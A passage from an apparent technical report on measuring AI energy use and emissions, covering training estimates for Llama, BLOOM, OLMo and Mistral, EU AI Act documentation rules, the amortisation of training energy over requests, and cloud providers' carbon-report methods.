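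The direction of the error also depends on the chip. Patterson and colleagues found that a V100 GPU drew 330 W during GPT-3's training, more than its 300 W rating. Google's TPU v3, rated at 450 W, drew only 245 to 310 W, including its share of the host's power.

Newkirk and colleagues propose a model to replace the ratings. It starts with the power of an idle server, about 1.9 kW, and adds an amount that rises with the arithmetic each server performs in a training step and then levels off. It uses different values for language models and image classifiers. Its average error in predicting a job's energy was about 11%, compared with 27% for the GPU ratings and 37% for the server rating. A chart in the same paper shows 22% and 42% for the two ratings, so the exact size of the model's advantage is uncertain.

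The model's error was only 5% on four jobs that Newkirk and colleagues had not used to fit it. These were also H100 jobs on at most nine servers, and two were nearly identical, so they don't show how accurate the model would be on a commercial cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that such clusters may behave differently.

With that caution, their measurements can improve the estimate for Llama 3.1. Its 39.3 million GPU-hours equal 4.9 million server-hours if each server held eight GPUs. At the measured 7.79 kW per server, training would have used 38 GWh, 39% more than the 27.5 GWh calculated from the GPU ratings. Using the server's rated power instead would give 50 GWh. A PUE of 1.1 would raise the 38 GWh estimate to about 42 GWh. If Meta kept records of its servers' power, it could replace these estimates with a measured value.

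Newkirk and colleagues give a similar example of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days in Iowa. They calculate 49 GWh with their model and 68 GWh with the server rating. Both totals are probably about a tenth too high, because the calculation adds 10% for power conversion, which PUE normally already includes. The choice of carbon intensity matters even more. The regional average is 428 kg of CO2e per MWh, but the figure for the power plants that respond to changes in demand is 806 kg.

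### What developers disclosed about newer models

Meta published the same kind of table for Llama 4 in 2025. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, again at 700 W. Together they come to 5.2 GWh for the GPUs and 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions. This is less than a fifth of the Llama 3.1 total, but it understates the training behind Llama 4 because the table omits Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used to help train both.

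Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grade such disclosures in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta receives a point for Llama 4's carbon emissions but none for energy, because it reported power in watts rather than an amount of energy. Meta had published the two numbers needed to calculate the energy, GPU-hours and power per GPU. It also receives no point for hardware, because it named the type of GPU but not how many it used.

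Most of Meta's competitors disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* lists ten companies that gave no information on the energy, carbon or water used to build their models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google and Mistral have both published environmental studies, but the underlying index grades disclosures about flagship models, so Google's measurement of Gemini prompts and Mistral's analysis of an older model presumably did not count. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed some questions and added companies in 2025.

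No developer of a leading commercial model seems to have published training energy or GPU-hours for a 2026 release. Outsiders therefore have to estimate even the GPU-hours, the term developers know best, which makes the formula least useful for the models most people now use.

### The EU's documentation duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, to record a figure for energy but not to publish it. Annex XI requires their technical documentation to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the consumption is unknown, the provider may base the figure on the computational resources used. The provider must also document those resources, for example as a number of arithmetic operations, along with the training time.

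The annex does not set a measurement boundary or prescribe a formula. Its wording seems to permit a calculation like Llama's, which multiplies GPU-hours by rated power and leaves out the host and building. An estimate that starts from arithmetic operations could be much less accurate unless the provider knows how fast its chips actually ran, as the GPT-3 example shows. The annex also doesn't state whether "energy consumption of the model" includes inference, though MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation.

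The main readers are regulators. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. It includes a form, reproduced in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, that marks who may receive each item. Companies that build products on a model should receive their items without asking. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose. ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* adds that the information must be necessary for the authorities' tasks. Energy consumption is among the items for authorities, so these rules give the public and independent researchers no right to see it.

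According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, providers of open-source models need not keep the technical documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a category covering the most capable models.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers still have no common method for producing the figure. From April to 15 May 2026, the Commission consulted on how to measure the energy used in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the responses will contribute to a measurement framework and possibly to an energy and emissions label for AI. The Commission does not appear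 to have published either by December 2026.

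## The energy of a model's whole development: BLOOM, OLMo and Mistral Large 2

Meta's GPU-hours for Llama cover only the runs that produced the released models. Before those runs, developers train smaller test models, compare designs and restart failed attempts. A few open projects have also published estimates for this development work, which ranged from a fifth of the energy in one project to 96% of the computing time in another.

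### BLOOM, from its GPUs to the whole project

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, developed in BigScience, a year-long project involving more than a thousand researchers. Its final training run took 118 days on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) starts with the GPUs' electricity and widens the measurement boundary in steps.

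The BLOOM researchers could not record the GPUs' power throughout the run, so they multiplied 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the A100's rated power of 400 W, which gives 433 MWh. They justified this by noting that the GPUs were busy nearly all the time.

To account for the other equipment, Luccioni and colleagues measured the cluster's power in three states. With the servers off and the network, storage and cooling running, it drew 27 kW. Turning on the servers without any work added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. Over the whole run, the first two loads used 257 MWh. The researchers call this idle consumption, but it is the base consumption of machines in use, not of spare machines.

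The BLOOM study had no manufacturing data for the actual servers, so it assumed 2,500 kg CO2e for a similar server and 150 kg for each GPU, spread over six years at 85% use.

| Added to the total | Energy | Emissions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 433 MWh | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Base power of servers, network, storage and cooling | 257 MWh | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Manufacture of servers and GPUs | | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |

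The first two rows seem to overlap, because a GPU's rated power and the servers' base power both include what the GPU draws when idle. The two rows add up to 690 MWh, but the measured 200 kW over 118 days comes to about 568 MWh, which would lower the 39.3 tonnes to about 32. On that basis, the estimate for the GPUs alone left out about a quarter of the electricity.

BLOOM's emissions were low mainly because French electricity released only 57 g of CO2e per kWh. Luccioni and colleagues put GPT-3's training emissions at 502 tonnes before facility overhead, 20 times BLOOM's 24.7. GPT-3's electricity was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive, and its training used 2.7 times as much energy. Outside estimates can be far off when the training location is unknown. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which models the emissions of many language models, puts BLOOM's at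 220 tonnes, compared with published values of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the site and electricity mix.

At rated power, the BigScience project's GPUs used 1,163 MWh in total. The final run accounted for 433 MWh, or 37%. Another 23% went to a model with 104 billion parameters, 14% to one with a billion, and 4% to evaluating models.

Luccioni and colleagues also estimate the whole project's emissions, including base power and manufacturing, at 123.8 tonnes, but this total appears to contain an arithmetic slip. They calculate 73.3 tonnes for the project's base power and manufacturing, then add this to the final model's 50.5 tonnes, which already include some of both. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the 66.3 tonnes from the project's GPUs instead would give about 140 tonnes.

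### OLMo's development runs, water and power swings

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, develops the OLMo family of open models. Its researchers have published two papers on the energy used to develop them. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, covered models with up to 13 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, covered the newer Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters.

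Both teams measured GPU power during the runs instead of assuming that the GPUs drew their rated power. For the earlier models, they logged one server in each run and multiplied its readings by the number of servers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, reports a reading every 25 ms.

| | OLMo, 2025 account | Olmo 3, 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Energy counted | GPUs and facility overhead | GPUs, rest of the servers and facility overhead |
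| Final runs | 913 MWh | 1,947 MWh |
| Development runs | 459 MWh | about 8,300 MWh |
| Generating synthetic training data | not reported | about 2,000 MWh |
| Emissions, with manufacturing | 493 t | 4,251 t |
| Water | 2.8 million litres | 15.9 million litres |

The 2026 account puts emissions at roughly eight times the earlier total and attributes the growth to larger models and a more complex development process. But part of the increase comes from counting more of the hardware. For Olmo 3, the team multiplied GPU energy by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers, a factor close to the one Luo and colleagues measured on their own server. Applying the same factor to the earlier models would reduce the increase to about fivefold.

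Power plants consumed all the water in both accounts. The Texas data centre where the institute trained most of its models cools its machines in a closed loop, so the researchers assumed that no water evaporates on site. By Google's rule for Gemini, which counts only on-site water, OLMo's water consumption would be zero. Water consumption also depends heavily on the local power supply. OLMo 2 13B, which the institute trained in Iowa, needed about 1.5 times as much energy as the 7B version but 4.4 times as much water, largely because Morrison and colleagues used a figure of 3.10 litres per kWh for Iowa's electricity and 1.29 for the Texas supply.

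The power logs also showed rapid swings. While OLMo 2 7B was training, its GPUs drew over 600 W each, more than 85% of their power rating. Whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model, each GPU's draw fell to just over 100 W, or about 15% of its rating. A single run can cause thousands of these drops, and grid operators struggle to balance large, sudden changes in demand.

### Post-training and synthetic data for Olmo 3

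After the main training run on a large body of text, developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step, a process called post-training. Morrison and colleagues believe they are the first to publish how much energy each stage of post-training uses.

Olmo 3 32B has an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. After the steps they share, post-training used 5.7 MWh for the instruction-following version and 98 MWh for the reasoning version, 17 times as much. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, software checks them, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The reasoning model's answers during this training averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them used 87% of its 98 MWh.

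Rated power would be a poor guide to energy use at this stage. The GPUs that wrote answers drew about 600 W each, but those that updated the model spent about 75% of the time waiting and drew only 130–220 W. Assuming the rated 700 W would overstate the second group's energy use at least threefold.

Post-training is still a small part of the final runs' energy use, since the 32B model's shared base needed 1,515 MWh. Development runs used far more energy than the final runs, taking 82% of the project's GPU-hours overall and more than 91% in every stage after the main training. The institute also ran models on another supercomputer to write and filter training data, and this work used slightly more energy than all the final runs together.

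### Why no multiplier transfers between projects

Final runs make up different shares of different projects, so an analyst can't use one standard share to scale up a figure like Meta's to include development. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a 2026 paper from Amazon by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, lists shares of 37% for BLOOM, 50% for OLMo and 4% for a speech model called Moshi. The 50% is a misreading of the 2025 OLMo account, which says that development had about 50% of the impact of training. The final runs therefore made up about two thirds of the combined impact. The 2026 OLMo account makes the same error when it describes the earlier share of development as about half.

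| Project | Basis of comparison | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Noor, an Arabic language model | Estimated energy | 80% |
| OLMo, 2025 account | Measured GPU energy with overhead | 67% |
| BLOOM | GPU energy at rated power | 37% |
| Apertus 1.5 | GPU-hours allocated to the project | about 22% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, without synthetic data | 18% |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | under 4% |

The share for Noor comes from *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), which estimated 10.7 MWh for research and development and 41.6 MWh for training the four main models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss open model, gives about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged training runs and 9 million for the whole project.

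Moshi's low share has the most detailed explanation. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 3,534 training runs from Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, along with the lab's totals for the text model inside Moshi. The whole project took about 3 million GPU-hours and used an estimated 5 GWh, based on rated power and an assumed 95% utilisation. Designing and tuning the model took 71% of the computing time. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Safety analyses and ablation studies, which retrain a model without one of its features to see how much that feature matters, took 11%.

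Moshi's novelty explains much of this. Researchers building a text model can test ideas on small versions and predict how a large one will behave, but they had little such experience with a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The final run for Moshi's text model, a more standard design, was 15.5% of that component's total. López-Rauhut and colleagues add that Kyutai was a new lab, so its records include exploratory work that an established lab would have done in earlier projects and not counted.

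The shares also depend on which runs count as final. BigScience released some of its smaller models, but Luccioni and colleagues count the training of those models as development of the 176B model. Counting the one-billion-parameter model as a final product would raise BLOOM's share from 37% to as much as 51%. The 2025 OLMo account, by contrast, included 84 MWh for unreleased models among its final runs. Moving that energy to development would lower OLMo's share from 67% to 60%.

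Meta's GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 imply 27.5 GWh at rated power. Scaling this by OLMo's ratio gives about 41 GWh for the whole project, while Moshi's ratio gives nearly 700 GWh. Neither result is very informative about Llama. There is some evidence that commercial labs are closer to Olmo 3 than to OLMo. The 2026 Olmo account cites an analysis by Denain and Wu, who estimated from financial disclosures that final runs take 10–23% of research computing expenditure at three major AI companies. But that is a share of spending across whole companies, so it doesn't convert directly into the energy of one model.

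Few studies cover these earlier and later stages. *From Cradle to Cloud* reviews 61 studies from 2019 to 2025, of which 36 cover inference and 31 cover training, but only eight cover experimentation and five cover data preparation. None treats post-training as a separate stage. The search for studies took place in autumn 2025, before the Olmo 3 account appeared, and the review warns that it may have missed some. Still, there are far too few cases to work out a typical ratio for each kind of model.

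### Mistral's assessment of a commercial model

BLOOM and OLMo are research projects, but Mistral Large 2 is a commercial model from the French company Mistral AI. In July 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of the model, which it carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the study. It has had more outside scrutiny than Google's figure for Gemini.

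Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these results:

| | Total as of January 2025 | One 400-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 t CO2e | 1.14 g CO2e |
| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL |
| Use of scarce materials, as antimony | 660 kg | 0.16 mg |

The study includes hardware manufacturing, cooling and the other parts of the servers, but not users' devices. It uses location-based emissions. The figures for one response cover the use of Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, and do not include a share of training.

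It is unclear what the 20,400 tonnes cover. Mistral AI describes them as the footprint of training the model but adds "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* interprets them as training plus 18 months of operation. Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months must include something besides the public use of that model. If the total includes all responses, the model can't have generated more than about 18 billion responses of 400 tokens each, because that many would account for all 20,400 tonnes on their own.

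Mistral AI argues that companies should have to publish the impact of training and of a single use, but that publishing inference's share of the total life-cycle impact could be optional. Its own statement doesn't give that share or separate training from use. It also leaves out the number of responses, the carbon intensity and the energy per response.

Readers can't calculate the energy behind Mistral's 1.14 g without the carbon intensity of the electricity. That figure would correspond to 3.1 Wh at the US grid average of 369 g per kWh, or 20 Wh at BLOOM's 57 g per kWh. The actual energy would be lower in both cases because part of the 1.14 g comes from making the hardware. Mistral's figure is about 12 times Gemini's location-based 0.093 g, but it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects efficiency because Google's figure was a median and Google did not publish the length of its answers.

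### Spreading training over answers

To include training in the energy of one answer, an analyst divides the training energy by the number of answers the model will produce before it is retired. A training run of 1,000 MWh, or a billion watt-hours, adds 1 Wh to each answer if the model produces a billion of them, but only 0.001 Wh if it produces a trillion. For a short chat answer that takes 0.34 Wh to produce, training would be three quarters of the combined energy at a billion answers and 0.3% at a trillion.

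Bashir and colleagues divide the problem into three choices:

- **The boundary of training.** If the 1,000 MWh covers only final runs and these are 18% of the project, as with Olmo 3, the full total is about 5,600 MWh and each of the billion answers receives 5.6 Wh.
- **The functional unit.** With an equal share per answer, a one-word reply and a long report both receive 1 Wh. If the analyst divides by output tokens instead and the average answer has 400, a 20-token reply receives 0.05 Wh and a 7,000-token one 17.5 Wh.
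- **The model's lifetime use.** Nobody knows this when training ends, because it depends on future customers and on when a better model appears.

They favour output tokens as the unit for language models, since providers already count them for billing. For comparisons with image or speech models, they suggest using the time a request occupies a processor. They calculate that two defensible reports on the same model could differ more than a hundredfold in the training share of a request. This is close to a worst case because it assumes all three choices shift the result in the same direction.

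The table gives their estimates of the share of each request's emissions that comes from training, at four daily request volumes, for a model that took 45,000 MWh to train.

| Boundary of training | 10 million requests | 100 million requests | 2.5 billion requests | 10 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Including development | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

The second row appears to assume that development multiplies the training total by about five, a ratio taken from BLOOM, and such ratios don't transfer reliably between models. The effect of request volume is much more certain. Leaving out training changes the result modestly for a service with billions of requests a day, but it omits nearly all of the energy for a little-used model.

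The number of requests a model must answer to match its training energy also depends on how efficiently it runs. In tests with chat prompts on one GPU, the 2025 OLMo account found that OLMo 2 7B would need about 1 billion requests if they arrived one per second, and 21 billion if they all arrived together, so that the GPU could batch them. BLOOM used about 4 Wh per request in an early trial without batching. At that rate, it would need about 110 million requests to match the 433 MWh its GPUs used in training.

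### Reuse, distillation and early retirement

Developers often build new models from old ones, so the same training energy can be counted in several accounts. Both versions of Olmo 3 32B start from the same base model, which took 1,515 MWh to train. If each version's account included all of that energy, the base would add 3,030 MWh to their combined total, although the institute trained it only once. The logged runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 1.1 GWh, but they continued from Apertus 1.0, whose main training had taken roughly 5 GWh.

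If every company that deploys a widely used open model such as Llama 3 reported the model's full training emissions, the same emissions could be counted thousands of times and the combined total would be meaningless. If none did, the emissions would be missing from the accounts altogether. Bashir and colleagues describe three possible rules: only the original developer reports the training emissions, the developer publishes an amount to add for each download or request, or each user declares a fraction and explains it. None has become standard. The second requires a forecast of total use, which even the developer of an open model can't observe.

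Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model can give similar answers with less energy. Suppose that distilling a model takes 100 MWh and saves 0.1 Wh per answer. The savings equal the energy used after a billion answers. If the developer trained the larger model mainly as a teacher, and that took another 5,000 MWh, it takes 51 billion answers. According to *From Cradle to Cloud*, studies almost never report the energy used to make distilled models or compare it with the later savings.

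Updates also make it unclear when training ends. A company can treat each update as a new model with its own energy total, or add the update's energy to the old total and divide by the number of answers still to come. Either method works, but switching between them would make a model's figures jump without any change in the energy used.

Retiring a model early raises the training energy assigned to each answer. Commercial models don't last long. Bashir and colleagues list lifetimes of about 13 months for Claude 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4. Suppose a company expects 10 billion answers from a model that took 1,000 MWh to train, and so assigns 0.1 Wh to each. If it withdraws the model after 4 billion answers, it has accounted for only 400 MWh of the training energy. Bashir and colleagues recommend revising the forecast regularly and, at retirement, spreading the remainder over the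 answers the model gave, which here raises the figure to 0.25 Wh. Only the provider can make that correction, because only it knows how many answers there were.

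## Carbon reports from cloud providers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft give each cloud customer a report on the emissions from that customer's use of their data centres. They calculate these figures from electricity bills, power readings and usage logs that outside researchers don't have. Even so, none of the reports gives the emissions of a single AI model, request or token.

### How Google divides its electricity among customers

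Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes how the company calculates each customer's carbon footprint from the power its machines use. Google records the power use of every machine each hour and assigns the energy to internal services, the software behind its products.

Google divides the energy a machine uses to do work among the services running on it, according to how much each service used the central processor (CPU) in a given hour. It divides the energy the machine would use even when idle according to the processors, memory and storage each service has reserved, whether or not the service uses them. It then allocates cooling and other building overhead in proportion to the energy already assigned.

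Suppose two services, A and B, share a machine that uses 1,000 Wh in an hour, of which 400 Wh is idle energy. Overhead adds 100 Wh. A accounts for 75% of the CPU use, but both have reserved the same capacity.

| Energy or emissions | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for work (600 Wh), by CPU use | 450 Wh | 150 Wh |
| Idle energy (400 Wh), by reserved capacity | 200 Wh | 200 Wh |
| Overhead (100 Wh), by energy assigned so far | 65 Wh | 35 Wh |
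| Total | 715 Wh | 385 Wh |
| Emissions at 400 g CO2e per kWh | 286 g | 154 g |

B receives 35% of the energy for 25% of the work because it kept capacity on standby.

CPU use is a poor basis for dividing a machine's energy between services when its accelerators do most of the computing. If service A prepared data on the CPU while service B ran a model on the accelerators, this method could attribute most of B's energy to A. The error disappears when only one service uses the machine, which is probably common for large models.

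Google calculates location-based emissions by multiplying each hour's energy use by the grid's carbon intensity in that hour, using data from the company Electricity Maps. Where hourly data is missing, it uses a national annual average. It calculates market-based emissions by reducing the location-based result by the share of the region's electricity that it matched with clean purchases in the previous year. At a share of 70%, A's 286 g would become 86 g.

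Google then divides each service's emissions among the items on its price list, in proportion to the quantity sold multiplied by the list price. Suppose one service provides a small model at $1 per million tokens and a large one at $10, and customers buy a billion tokens of each. If the service emitted 1,100 kg, Google would assign 100 kg to the small model and 1,000 kg to the large one, even if the large model used only four times as much energy. If Google halved the large model's price and sales stayed the same, the large model's emissions would fall to 917 kg and the small model's would rise to 183 kg, even though neither model's energy use had changed. Finally, Google assigns each customer a share of an item's emissions equal to the customer's share of the units sold in that region.

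Google allocates Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions to customers by their share of Google Cloud's worldwide electricity use. It therefore assigns the same manufacturing emissions per kilowatt-hour to a customer that rents accelerators as to one that stores files, although they use very different hardware.

Until 2026, Google's reports also did not assign some AI emissions to the services that caused them. In the release notes for Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint*, the company said that from January 2026 it would assign "previously unallocated AI inference model emissions" to those services, mainly Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models. The change brought the reports closer to the method of its Gemini study. But Google spreads the added emissions over everything those services sell, so it may assign some to a Vertex AI customer that runs no inference. Customers who compare December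 2025 with January 2026 may also mistake the accounting change for a rise in their own use.

No third party has verified Google's customer figures, although an outside reviewer examined the method.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's reports

Amazon Web Services (AWS) replaced its Customer Carbon Footprint Tool in 2026 with a free console called AWS Sustainability. Sustainability staff can use it without access to billing (AWS, 2026).

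AWS starts with a whole region's electricity use, which it takes from utility bills or estimates until the bills arrive. Under Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025), it divides the resulting emissions among server racks according to their planned power draw, the average power it expects each rack to need at peak times. It then divides each rack's emissions among the services that use it. If a service has its own racks, AWS divides the service's emissions among customers according to how much they use it. Otherwise, it divides them according to the revenue from each customer, after removing discounts.

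Amazon illustrates the steps with a hypothetical region that emits 500 tonnes. It assigns 400 tonnes to racks with 80% of the planned power, 100 of those to a service that accounts for 25% of the racks' use, and 60 of those to a customer who brings in 60% of the service's revenue.

Dividing emissions by planned power can misstate AI's share. Suppose accelerator racks account for 80% of a region's planned power but draw half of their planned amount on average, while the other racks draw 90% of theirs. The accelerator racks then use 69% of the electricity but are assigned 80% of the emissions. If they instead drew a larger fraction of their planned power than the other racks, their emissions would be understated. Google's hourly readings avoid this problem.

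| | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Only for customers in a private preview | Not reported, but customers can calculate an estimate |
| Accounting basis for electricity | Location-based and market-based | Location-based and market-based |
| Scopes | 1, 2 and parts of 3 | 1, 2 and parts of 3 |
| Delay | About half a month | Two to three weeks, with a recalculation the next year |
| Detail | Project, service and region | Account, region and three named services |

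AWS customers estimate their energy use by dividing their location-based Scope 2 emissions by the grid's carbon intensity. For example, 100 kg at 0.4 kg per kWh gives 250 kWh. This only reverses the last step of AWS's calculation, so any error in splitting the electricity among customers remains. In *Calculate your energy usage*, AWS tells customers not to use the result for optimisation.

Publishing quickly also makes the figures less accurate. AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool Release Notes* explain that the company used more estimates to shorten the delay by two months. It replaces them with data from utility bills by June of the following year. The notes also list several corrections. AWS had overestimated location-based emissions in Frankfurt by about 29% for more than a year, and it underestimated emissions in Mumbai and Calgary from January 2026. Although an outside firm had assured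 the October 2025 method, AWS found in April 2026 that its calculations had omitted one day of hardware emissions from every month.

AWS recalculates past data when its method changes, according to its *Carbon emissions* guide. Its customers can therefore compare years more reliably than Google's customers can across Google's method change in January 2026.

Different accounting periods make Google's and AWS's carbon reports harder to compare. Google spreads a server's manufacturing emissions over four years and AWS over six. A server whose manufacture caused 1,200 kg of emissions would add 300 kg a year to Google's reports but 200 kg to AWS's. For buildings, Google uses 20 years and AWS 50.

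Microsoft is also changing tools and will retire its Emissions Impact Dashboard on 31 March 2027 in favour of Azure Carbon Optimization, according to Llopis-Garcia. Both tools cover all three emissions scopes for customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The dashboard gives total emissions for each subscription, while Carbon Optimization reports them for individual resources, such as a virtual machine. This is more detail than Google or AWS offers, but it doesn't show emissions for each AI model.

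### Estimating emissions from a cloud bill

Customers who want to see the assumptions can make their own estimate. Cloud Carbon Footprint, an open-source program, takes usage data from AWS, Google Cloud and Azure and converts it into energy and location-based emissions:

Emissions = usage × energy per unit of usage × PUE × carbon intensity + embodied emissions

The usage might be hours of rented processor time or gigabytes of storage. The energy per unit comes from general assumptions about the hardware, not from the provider's meters.

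This approach works poorly for accelerators because their power draw varies so much. In Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs drew about five times as much power on average as they did while the coding agent paused to run a test. A customer pays the same hourly price in both cases. Billing data alone don't show whether a GPU was busy or waiting, so the estimate depends on an assumed level of use.

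Estimates are even harder to make for purchased tokens. The bill lists the number of tokens but not the type of accelerator, the hours it ran or how many other requests it processed at the same time. To use the formula, a customer would need the energy per token, which the provider doesn't publish.

### Buying a model through an API

Suppose a company's customer-support software sends questions to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet. The information the company can get about its emissions depends on who sells it the model.

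Google Cloud's *Services covered by Carbon Footprint* lists Vertex AI, the Gemini API and Cloud TPU separately, so a customer's emissions from these services appear under an AI product. The data that customers can download gives emissions by month, project, service and location, but it has no field for energy, model, request or token, according to the *Carbon Footprint export data schema*.

The company could put its support software in a separate project and divide the project's emissions by the tokens on its bill. If the project emitted 12 kg and used 60 million tokens, the average would be 0.2 g per 1,000 tokens. The company could use this figure in its annual accounts, but it is not a measurement of the model. Part of the result reflects list prices, so a company that compared two models this way to find the more efficient one might only learn which was cheaper. An average over all tokens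 also hides the difference between reading a prompt and writing an answer.

AWS gives less detail. Its console lists emissions from rented servers, storage and content delivery separately and groups everything else under "Other" (TechInformed's *AWS gives cloud customers annual water withdrawal estimates*). Emissions from purchased tokens are therefore combined with those from unrelated services such as databases. Alexis Bateman, AWS's head of sustainability, said, "You can't break out AI yet, but it is part of the total bucket" (Trellis' *Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data* (2026)). If a company runs an open model on rented GPU servers, the emissions appear under rented servers, along with those from its non-GPU servers.

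If the company buys directly from a model developer that rents its machines from a cloud provider, the company receives no cloud report for those requests. The provider assigns the emissions to the developer's account, and the developer would have to divide them among its own customers.

Suppose the provider assigns 10,000 tonnes to a developer, of which 6,000 come from training and experiments and 4,000 from answering requests. A customer that bought 1% of the tokens would receive 40 tonnes if the developer counted only inference, but 100 tonnes if it divided the full 10,000. Even the 40 tonnes would be wrong if the customer used mostly small models. A developer that rents from both Google and AWS would also have to combine figures based on different rules.

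### A four-tier method for purchased inference

Companies increasingly need a figure for their cloud emissions. Under revised European standards, large companies are to report emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services separately within Scope 3 from 2027, where applicable. Llopis-Garcia proposes a four-tier method for calculating this figure, in which the tier depends on what the customer knows about each service it buys.

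| Tier | What the customer has | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The supplier's carbon figure for this customer | Use the supplier's figure |
| 2a | Exact numbers of tokens for each model | Multiply weighted tokens by an emission factor |
| 2b | Numbers of messages or users | Estimate the tokens, then calculate as in 2a |
| 1 | Only the amount spent | Multiply spending by an average for the IT sector |

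No major AI provider offers the independently assured figures that Tier 3 requires. Tier 1 multiplies spending by a sector average, which is easy but crude. Llopis-Garcia uses an average of 0.118 kg CO2e per euro, so €1,000 of AI services would count as about 118 kg before adjusting for inflation, whichever model the company bought. For the same purchase, the spending-based estimate is between 1.7 and 12.3 times the token-based one.

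In one worked example, the token-based method gives 8.5 kg CO2e a year for a firm with 200 people. This assumes that about 5% of conversations use a reasoning mode, a share measured on Anthropic's Claude in early 2025. If 24% did, the total would be 12.9 kg. The method gives much larger results for heavy users, with 2.1 tonnes for fifty software developers using coding agents on a mid-sized model, or 8.3 tonnes on a leading one.

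The factors come from measurements of open models, which Llopis-Garcia groups into three size classes. A closed model goes into a class based on its seller's pricing tier unless its size is public. Names such as "mini" or "flash" usually indicate the smallest class, but three 2026 models from this tier turned out to be large enough for the largest class. Emissions per token differ by a factor of twelve between classes. Microsoft's usage reports for its Copilot office assistant don't show which model was used, so customers have to assume the largest class unless Microsoft tells them otherwise.

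Llopis-Garcia acknowledges that "accuracy against metered energy is untested". The main factor, 0.039 kg per million billed tokens for a mid-sized model, seems too low. It is at the bottom of its stated range, and a less efficient server set-up would multiply it by 2.8. Published estimates for comparable models imply 2.4 to 7.2 times as much energy, though most of those estimates are also calculated rather than metered.

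In another token-based method, published in 2026, Bistline and colleagues assume 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, then multiply by a PUE of 1.10. A million tokens, 85% of them input, would therefore use 0.46 kWh. At the US average of 369 g per kWh, the electricity alone would account for 0.17 kg of emissions, more than four times the 0.039 kg calculated earlier for roughly the same mix. A company can therefore report very different emissions for the same tokens depending on which of these two documented methods it chooses, and no public meter data shows which is more accurate.

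### Proposals for reporting energy per request

A supplier could improve these estimates considerably by publishing the kilowatt-hours each model uses per million tokens. Llopis-Garcia's method already has an input for this figure. If a supplier stated 0.5 kWh per million tokens and a customer used 40 million, the electricity would be 20 kWh, or 8 kg of CO2e at 0.4 kg per kWh. The customer would then add the estimated shares for hardware, construction and training. Suppliers would also need to agree on the measurement boundary and on how to weight input and output tokens so that their figures could be compared.

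The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, wants much more detail. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2026) proposes that companies report:

- the energy of each AI task and each stage of a model's life, with the place, time and type of electricity;
- emissions and water use, including those of the supply chain;
- the footprint of each prompt, shown to the user in real time.

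It also calls for international standards, and for companies to publish their assumptions and raw data so that others can check the results.

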